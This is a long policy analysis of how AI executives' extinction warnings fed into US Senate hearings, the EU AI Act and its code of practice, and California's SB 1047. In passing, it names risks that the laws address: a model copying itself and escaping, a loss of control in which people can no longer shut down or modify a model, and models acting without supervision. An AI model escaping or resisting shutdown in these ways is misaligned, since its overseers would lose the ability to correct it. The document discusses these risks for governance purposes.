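Toner volunteered the starkest warning of the day. She said that outsiders tend to hear talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, but many people inside the leading companies thought they might build it in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. Many of them also believed that building it would be extremely disruptive at the least and could at worst lead to "literal human extinction". Toner was reporting their beliefs, and said she did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard the technology would be to control.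 Given that uncertainty, she argued for measures that would be worth having in any case, including transparency rules, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

When Blumenthal asked for predictions of when AI would be as smart as people, Saunders volunteered an estimate of catastrophic risk. He said he had put the chance of a "catastrophically dangerous" system within roughly three years at 10 percent or more, and that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. His estimate was of the chance that such a system would exist, not that it would cause a disaster. He thought it would probably take longer, but said he had left OpenAI because it was not taking even that chance seriously enough.

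Blumenthal also read aloud a resignation message from Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI. Leike had written that the company was not on course to solve the safety problems of its next models. Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they agreed, and Saunders and Mitchell did. Saunders also described a gap in the law. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it or lose their shares. Toner explained that existing whistleblower laws might not help because they generally protect people who report illegal acts, and neglecting the safety of an AI model may not be illegal.

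Harris attached to his written testimony quotations from chief executives asking for regulation, and offered them as evidence that rules would not stifle innovation. He contrasted these statements with the conduct of the companies' lobbyists, who in his experience set out "to kill or hobble" every AI bill. He said the Senate should take the chief executives at their word.

Mitchell disagreed with the framing of the danger. She said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and she thought developers should build systems for specific tasks, which are easier to test and control. Blumenthal closed by saying that it did not matter much when human-level AI arrived, because abuses were already happening and the consequences of getting it wrong were too serious to justify waiting.

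### How much the industry shaped the hearings

The July 2023 and September 2024 sessions were among the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that began with Altman's. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed all six, covering 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, looking for assumptions about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators accepted. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme.

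Three assumptions stood out. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped to help with climate change and cancer but that its current systems could not yet do so. Two months later Blumenthal called curing cancer one of AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. The second was that AI is inevitable, which Leach sees in Blumenthal's remark that a pause would not happen. The third was that American companies must stay ahead because they carry American values, which makes strict rules seem foreign. Leach concludes that together these beliefs let speculation about the future replace evidence and drew attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage.

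Leach's example of Altman and Blumenthal is persuasive, and the analysis explains why senators who spoke of extinction never seriously discussed stopping development. But Leach overstates the case by writing that neither man would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power. Both supported licensing, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a license.

The evidence that these ideas came from industry is weaker. Leach quotes an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker used it in May 2023, four months before the executive testified. Leach also writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts their number at ten of sixteen, but the paper's own appendix lists 21 people. Only eight are listed simply as current members of the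 industry. The total is 13 with the addition of academics with industry ties, such as Bengio, and former employees, such as Saunders, who came to criticize their old company.

Leach does not report how often each theme occurred or whether a second reader would have found the same themes, and includes no section on limitations. In a footnote, Leach sets aside lobbying and research funding, which may matter more than testimony. Leach also assumes from the start that AI models only copy patterns in their training data, and so treats any forecast of large benefits as hype.

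### Do extinction warnings distract lawmakers?

Many critics argue that dramatic warnings of extinction use up lawmakers' limited time while people suffer now from biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collected the main versions of this objection. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in the same technology. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on harms already known, and the philosopher David Thorstad argued that politicians can use distant dangers to hide their failure to deal with present ones.

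The objection has supporters inside the industry too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention. This position was convenient for Meta because it was releasing powerful models that anyone could download.

Swoboda and colleagues restated the objection as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy while they push for self-regulation, it helps companies steer public debate toward the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today. For each effect, they then asked whether it exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone.

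They found the argument "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives in many industries have dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Politicians also kept acting on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California passed laws on deepfakes.

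These examples show that extinction warnings did not stop all work on present harms, but not how much more lawmakers would have done without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

Experiments can test whether extinction talk distracts the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a source of benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about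 immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. But the experiments did not measure what legislators do. A survey participant can be very worried about both, while a committee that spends a day on rogue AI has one day fewer for biased lending. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is a poor approximation of months of lobbying by company heads.

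Voters' priorities may still limit the effect on politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. A senator who wants to please voters would therefore have little reason to drop those subjects to talk about extinction.

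The subcommittee's record gives the objection little support. Two of its six hearings, on journalism and election deepfakes, were entirely about present problems. In July 2023, straight after testimony about pandemics and loss of control, Blumenthal's first question was about the next election. Leach finds that the hearings neglected existing harms, but attributes this to the promise of future benefits and does not list extinction among the dominant themes. Harris, whose work was on bias and deepfakes, told the senators in 2024 that he had attended conferences with researchers trying to prevent human extinction and found almost no disagreement about policy. Both groups wanted licensing, registration, liability and ways to trace AI-generated content.

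Senator Klobuchar told the same hearing that two bills on a present harm, the use of AI in elections, had passed the Rules Committee but were stuck before reaching the Senate floor. She blamed opposition from Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader.

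## The European Union: from the extinction statement to the AI Act and after

The European Union was already writing an AI law when the warnings began. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then had to agree on a final text. The draft sorted AI by use, banning a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their behavior, and setting strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. It contained little on general-purpose models, which people can put to almost any use. European politicians therefore didn't need the warnings to justify a law, but they used them to argue that it was urgent. Later the question was whether the law should cover general-purpose models.

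### The warnings reach Parliament, April to June 2023

Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) answered the pause letter in April with *A call to action on very powerful AI*. They came from across the political spectrum and included Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, the two rapporteurs responsible for steering the AI Act through Parliament. The signers shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without specifying which. They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention.

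That was a generous reading of a letter whose main demand was a six-month pause, which the twelve did not support. But they did promise rules within the AI Act specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a world summit, and asked laboratories to make sure they kept control of what they were building. Max Tegmark, president of the institute that published the pause letter, was delighted. The Jerusalem Post quoted his reply to the charge of alarmism: "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing."

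Altman's standing in Brussels was lower than in Washington. On 24 May, eight days after asking the Senate for licensing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the new law. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, accused him of attempting blackmail. In The Star's *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023), the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak also called it blackmail, and Tudorache said he did not see the rules being diluted. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The extinction statement, which he signed, was published on 30 May.

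The full Parliament debated the bill on 13 June. Much of the official record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), is about police use of facial recognition. Benifei opened by mentioning alarms about human extinction, which he said often came from the big technology companies that feared what they had created. He then said that Parliament had been working on existing risks rather than futuristic ones. He saw value in the warnings because people who used to say regulation would hold back innovation now agreed that rules were necessary. Tudorache similarly argued that it was the right time to regulate partly because "digital giants" were increasingly "fearing their own products".

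Both rapporteurs used the executives' fear to defend a law written to address other dangers, but neither endorsed that fear. Breton kept a greater distance, saying that the EU had not waited for these appeals before acting and that the task was to set a clear framework, not to pause.

Only one speaker, Alessandro Panza, an Italian member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, named Altman. He cited Altman and Musk as famous figures who had urged caution, then warned against a "bulimia" of rules that would burden small firms. Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, cited the pause letter and borrowed its phrase about losing control of civilization. But she went on to praise labels for AI-generated content and bans on social scoring and subliminal manipulation, which would do little to prevent a loss of control. Francesca Donato, an Italian independent, supported the regulation but said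 a doubt remained about AI developing out of control, the danger that Musk and more than a thousand others had raised when they called for a moratorium.

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, came closest to arguing from the size of the risk. She said half of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 saw a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Her comparison supports requiring developers to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it. But it relies on a survey that reflects only the views of the researchers who chose to answer, and the danger she then described was disinformation. Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, quoted a similar warning about the existential threat from Geoffrey Hinton, the pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the law should focus on the intended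 use of the technology.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position the next day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported.

### OpenAI's lobbying

Six days after the vote, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed what OpenAI had been asking for in private, drawing on documents that Time magazine had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September, OpenAI told officials in a seven-page white paper that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although people could use it in high-risk ways.

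OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, and the right to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long assessment first. Parliament approved a text without the amendment. That text instead gave foundation models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, safeguards against illegal content and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Time that it supported the separate category for foundation models.

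"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, thought OpenAI was effectively asking officials to trust it to regulate itself. He complained that companies said "please regulate us" and boasted of their precautions, but refused when lawmakers proposed making those precautions a legal minimum. OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had since changed a great deal, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

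Perrigo shows that OpenAI asked for changes and that several of them happened, but he doesn't show that OpenAI caused them. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same general outcome. The charge of hypocrisy also needs qualifying, because the white paper was about GPT-3, while Altman's warnings and licensing proposal were about much more powerful systems.

Leufer's complaint still holds despite this defense, because it is about precautions OpenAI said it was already taking. In the white paper, OpenAI described its safety measures at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and cited those measures as a reason for lighter regulation. A legislator who quotes an executive's warning to justify a legal duty should expect the company to contest that duty once it is drafted, as AI companies did again in California in 2024.

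### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement

The most prominent European use of the warnings came on 13 September 2023, in the Commission president's annual speech to Parliament. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*, said that AI would improve healthcare and productivity but that people should not underestimate "the very real threats". She then read out the extinction statement in full, attributing it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts without naming any of them. AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, she added, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

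She proposed a global framework built on guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. Guardrails meant adopting the AI Act as soon as possible. Governance would include a world panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with scientists, technology companies and independent experts as members. To guide innovation, she announced that the EU would let AI start-ups use its supercomputers to train their models. She also wanted companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily before it took effect, and she cited the voluntary commitments that seven American companies had made to the White House that July.

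Little of this follows from a risk of extinction. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the statement, for other reasons, and access to supercomputers would help more companies build more capable models. The panel fits the warning best, since its members would at least study the danger. The quotation mainly added urgency to an existing program and gave von der Leyen a reason to ask Parliament and the Council to hurry.

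The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed most of the speech in *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023) but objected to its "pessimistic portrayal of AI". An Italian mailing-list post, *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, called the passage a textbook case of regulatory capture. The seats for companies on the panel and the reliance on voluntary commitments give that charge some support. But the speech also pressed for a binding law that OpenAI had lobbied to soften and that Altman had threatened to leave Europe over.

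### The fight over general-purpose models

By the autumn, Parliament and the Spanish government, which negotiated for the Council, were close to agreeing on a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page paper against it, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which argues that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". IBM had made the same argument to the US Senate in May.

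The three governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier approach, and proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A European body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and did not correct themselves, the EU could study the failures and then design sanctions.

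The paper does not discuss catastrophe, although all three governments had heard the warnings by then. They were worried about competition and wanted European companies that could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were building their own foundation models.

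European developers had been making this case since the summer. In July, the German AI Association (2023) accepted that regulation combined with investment could help innovation, but argued that the draft covered almost any advanced software instead of focusing on real threats. It wanted European systems that could compete with American and Chinese ones. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, asked negotiators to regulate high-risk applications rather than the underlying models.

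The developers had a fair point about the cost of compliance, which a large American company can absorb more easily than a start-up. But that is an argument for exempting smaller models, which a tiered law does. Altman had asked the Senate for something similar. The three governments rejected the tiers as well, which would have left the most powerful American models with no binding duty except the model card.

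Events at OpenAI undercut the case for self-regulation almost immediately. Its board had dismissed Altman on 17 November, the day before the paper circulated, and he was back within a week. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, thought the affair showed why Europe needed strict rules, given the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few influential companies. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in May, wrote that nobody could trust companies to regulate AI when "even their own internal governance can be deeply conflicted", according to Fortune (2023). This argument was easier to make than the one from extinction, because it drew on a dispute in that week's news and didn't require anyone to accept a forecast.

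Benifei had already suggested on 15 November that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the rules on foundation models to later implementing acts, though he said that delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

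### What survives in the law

The AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, sets binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". Recital 110, which explains what systemic risk means, includes several of the ideas behind the warnings, but no article or recital names an AI executive or quotes the extinction statement.

The recital begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, safety and democratic processes. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The list also covers models that help with cyberattacks, control physical systems, copy themselves or train other models, as well as bias, disinformation and loss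 of privacy. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", far short of human extinction.

Two of these items closely match what company heads told the Senate in 2023. Altman had proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and Amodei had warned about biological weapons. The EU probably did not take the items from those hearings. Much of the list follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023 under the Hiroshima process, and parts of it had already appeared in the American companies' commitments to the White House. The companies therefore helped shape the law's description of catastrophic risk through negotiated texts, without being quoted. France, Germany and Italy had cited the Hiroshima process as a basis for self-regulation, but the EU put the same list of risks into a law with enforceable duties.

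Those duties are in the articles. The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add other models based on their capabilities. Altman had described both kinds of threshold to Senator Ossoff. The developer of a model in this tier must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

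This shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer. A company that thinks its very large model poses no systemic risk has to argue for an exemption, and the Commission decides whether to grant it. But the Act doesn't require developers to get a license or prove that a model is safe before releasing it. In that respect it is closer to the "registration" in Altman's written testimony than to the licensing he supported aloud.

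### The code of practice and the pressure for delay

The Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining to developers what assessing a systemic risk involved, and published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified with Amodei in 2023, chaired one of the groups that drafted it. The code's chapter on safety and security singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

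A company that signs must decide in advance what level of risk it considers unacceptable. By the time it releases a model, it must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. This report resembles the safety case Marcus wanted from developers, except that nobody has to approve the report before release.

The code is voluntary, though a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI, Musk's company, accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed public warnings in 2023, while Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Signing the code is more reliable evidence of commitment than signing a warning, because the AI Office can check a company's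 conduct against the code.

The argument about European competitiveness returned at the same time. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August. In November, however, it proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The Commission left in place the duties for models with systemic risk, the part of the Act that owes most to the warnings. Those duties were therefore in force while it was trying to delay protections against biased decisions, which critics of extinction talk consider more urgent. The Commission said the delay was needed because technical standards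 were not ready, so the proposal is not good evidence that the warnings had displaced those protections.

### The claim that AI would soon match human reasoning

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. The forecast was about AI's capabilities and included no warning. She used it to argue that the next budget would have to respond quickly to change.

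The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, formally requested the evidence behind the claim. The Commission answered about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it cited its own staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four named people: Bengio and three company heads (Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia). The claim therefore rested partly on company heads' statements.

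In an open letter that the council published on 10 November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces part of the letter. The signers called her claim unscientific and said she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose words they described as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". According to RTÉ, they asked her to examine companies' claims about their products carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. The National (2025) reported that they also thought she risked feeding a speculative bubble.

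A week later, when the letter had more than 200 signatures, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) expanded on the objection in *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They argued that such speculation was already shaping policy, citing as an example the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capability. Kris Shrishak works for the Irish council and had signed the letter.

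The objection is stronger against a forecast of capability than against a warning of danger, which at least appears to go against the speaker's commercial interest. When Altman says that AI will soon match human reasoning, he has an obvious interest in being believed, because investors pay for that prospect. Huang sells the chips that such systems need. Amodei, at least, was also more cautious than von der Leyen's version suggests. He had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His earliest possible date seems to have become the expected one by the time of her speech.

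The scientists weakened their case by leaving out Bengio, who does not run an AI company and is among the most cited researchers in the field. They also complained that the executives offered no "formal proof", which no forecast of technology could provide. Company heads do have relevant knowledge, since they see models months before outsiders do. A reasonable official would treat their forecasts as testimony from people who are informed but have a stake in the matter, and would check them against independent measurements. The Commission's answer gave little sign that it had done so. Even if AI's later progress bears out the forecast, that would not show that it was made on good grounds.

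*Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned web profile and a weak source, reports that a Commission spokesperson defended von der Leyen's remark as responsible planning for rapid development rather than a firm prediction. That would be a sensible reason for a flexible budget, but it doesn't fit the words "we expect".

In June 2026, von der Leyen addressed Amodei in person at a meeting of G7 and technology leaders in Evian, France. American authorities had just forced Anthropic to block access to its newest models on national security grounds. She told the meeting that Europeans and Americans shared an interest in their citizens and companies being able to "safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. She had used the developers' warning in 2023 to call for guardrails, and was now also asking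 for access to their models.

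## California's SB 1047 in 2024: the warnings in the record, the veto at the end

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would require developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophe. California's legislature passed it within seven months, while Blumenthal and Hawley did not publish the text of their licensing bill that year. The committees that considered SB 1047 read many pages of executives' warnings, none of which appear in the bill.

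### What the bill required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Its calculation threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million substantially retraining such a model.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol that included tests. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every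 year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could be up to $10 million, in addition to any damages.

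Amendments to the bill shifted the burden of proof from developers to the attorney general. As staff explained in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version let a developer avoid most of the duties only by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. The final version instead required "reasonable care," and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a developer had not taken it. Developers would still have had to produce and publish much of the evidence.

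### Findings that quote nobody

The bill opens with four findings. In the first two, the legislature praises California's lead in AI and lists the technology's benefits, from medicine to wildfire forecasting. In the third, the only one that describes a danger, it warns that AI without proper human control might enable "novel threats" to the public, for example by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. The fourth gives the state an essential role in avoiding the most severe risks while keeping AI research open to academics and start-ups.

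The bill's findings do not name any executive or company, cite either of the 2023 open letters or mention extinction. They mostly address people misusing AI, which is closer to Amodei's testimony about biological weapons than to Altman's 2015 warning about a machine with its own goals. The bill's definition of critical harm is broader than the findings and also covers harm by a model acting largely by itself.

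The drafters left the quotations to the committee reports, a practice Shobe found that Congress's own drafting lawyers recommend. This made the bill's findings hard to attack, but a judge weighing a constitutional challenge would have learned from them only that the legislature thought a danger was possible, not why it thought so.

### The April analysis: three uses of the executives' words

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 April. In their analysis for members, staff quoted the central passages of the pause letter and the full extinction statement. They noted that Musk had signed the first, and they listed four executives who had signed the second: Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They used both texts to argue that regulation was "especially urgent" because of the existential risks many people believed AI posed.

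Staff read more into the extinction statement than it contains. They wrote that it highlighted the risk from "unethical AI development", although the signers did not mention ethics in it and a well-meaning laboratory could cause the accident they feared. Staff also concluded that the need to respond "now" was evident, but the statement gives no date.

Staff also reminded members that in 2018 the state legislature had endorsed 23 principles for developing AI, which came from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Hassabis had endorsed them too. Staff emphasized the principle that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". Legislators who called the danger imaginary would therefore contradict the legislature's earlier position as well as the company heads.

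The bill's supporters supplied the quotations. One of its three official sponsors, the outside groups that promote a bill in California, was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the center that had published the extinction statement. The center quoted the statement in its letter of support. It had collected executives' signatures for a sentence that proposed no policy, and now cited them in favor of a particular one. Altman and Hassabis had not endorsed SB 1047 by signing the statement, though citing their signatures was not dishonest. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, also supported the bill and asked for a stricter version with more independent auditing.

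The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff used a second set of statements to argue that the bill's duties were practical. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and protect unreleased models from theft. The staff pointed out that "the very companies that would be regulated by this bill" had committed to similar safeguards. They also quoted Altman's written testimony to Congress, in which he called it vital for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release and publishing the results, and described how OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4.

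This was a better use of an executive's words, because Altman was writing about testing and the bill required it. The passage included the assurance about "extensive testing" that Hawley would read to Helen Toner five months later. Hawley wanted to know whether it was true, while the California staff assumed it was. Even if it was true, it showed only that OpenAI could run such tests, not that the company was willing to let a state sue over their quality.

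The third use was to rebut an opponent. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress had written that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Staff answered that this stood "in direct contrast" to what industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said, and quoted the extinction statement again. They also cited endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the statement.

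The extinction warning is a good reply to Chamber of Progress's claim that the danger had "no basis in reality", because the heads of the industry's leading laboratories had signed it. But it does not address the trade group's other complaint, that the certification rules were "hopelessly unworkable". Staff partly agreed with that complaint. They asked who would decide which benchmarks made a model powerful enough to fall under the bill, and they found some of its language "arguably overly vague".

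### The employees' letter and what the companies had acknowledged

In June the bill reached the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began their analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with three paragraphs from a two-week-old open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the letter, current and former employees of leading AI companies described risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". "AI companies themselves have acknowledged these risks," they wrote.

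Staff made two small mistakes when they introduced the letter. They dated it 2 June instead of 4 June, and they attributed it to OpenAI employees, although Time reported that two of the thirteen signers were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They also dropped the footnotes, so committee members could not see what the companies had acknowledged.

The footnotes cite one statement from each of three companies. OpenAI wrote that artificial general intelligence would bring a serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents and disruption to society, and that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential." Anthropic wrote that if it built a system much more competent than human experts, with goals that conflicted with people's interests, "the consequences could be dire". Google DeepMind wrote that future systems could plausibly carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people and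 develop weapons, and that poorly aligned models might do harm without anyone intending it.

These passages acknowledge serious danger, including loss of control, but none of the three mentions human extinction. OpenAI came closest when it promised to be as careful as if the risks were existential, though it did not claim in that sentence that they were. The employees had also shortened the statements by joining separate passages with ellipses.

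The letter's last footnote quotes better evidence, the extinction statement. The employees listed it among the warnings from "other AI experts", although the heads of all three companies had signed it. If the employees had cited it as evidence of the companies' views, their claim would have covered extinction too, at least for the companies' leaders.

The committee's staff relied heavily on the letter. They quoted its phrase about human extinction twice, the second time when they called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" against that outcome. They also repeated several pages of the Senate analysis, which put the names of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before a second committee. But they acknowledged how little anyone knew. They wrote that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and they thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4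 could cause a critical harm.

The employees wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous ways of raising concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. They also complained of the gap in whistleblower law that Toner described to the US Senate that September, but they did not ask for a testing law.

The bill changed in a way that fits this complaint. In June it protected only employees who reported that a developer was breaking the new rules. Wiener promised the committee that he would expand those protections, and the final text also covered employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The letter may not have caused the change, since others had noticed the same gap. Still, of the public warnings, the letter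 most closely matches an operative clause in SB 1047, and it came from staff rather than executives.

Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that seven Democrats on the privacy committee and one member with no party listed voted for the bill on 18 June, while the three Republicans did not vote.

### Wiener's own case

In his statement in the two committee analyses, Wiener began with AI's benefits for medicine, climate science and clean power. He then argued that the state had seen the consequences of letting new technology grow unchecked, and that developers of the most powerful systems should take "basic precautions" against serious risks to public safety. He did not quote an executive or mention extinction.

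He cited the companies' conduct instead. He told critics that the bill's duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". By late August he was calling SB 1047 a "reasonable, light-touch bill" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*).

The language grew milder as it came closer to becoming law. Staff and outside supporters wrote about human extinction, Wiener spoke of serious risks and basic precautions, and the legislature found only that AI "may" have the potential to create new threats. Wiener needed votes from colleagues who were hearing from the industry that the bill was science fiction, so he presumably saw little to gain from the word "extinction".

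### "Hypothetical" and "unscientific"

Business groups mostly argued that the bill was unworkable. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to "vague, overbroad and impractical" standards and to making developers liable for failing to foresee what other people might do with their models. Its coalition also complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. IBM had made a similar argument in the U.S. Senate, and three European governments had made one in Brussels.

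Some of these attacks targeted provisions that no longer existed. In August CalChamber was still telling members that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. The privacy committee's amendments had removed that mechanism in June, partly because CalChamber had shown that developers would have to judge a model before it existed.

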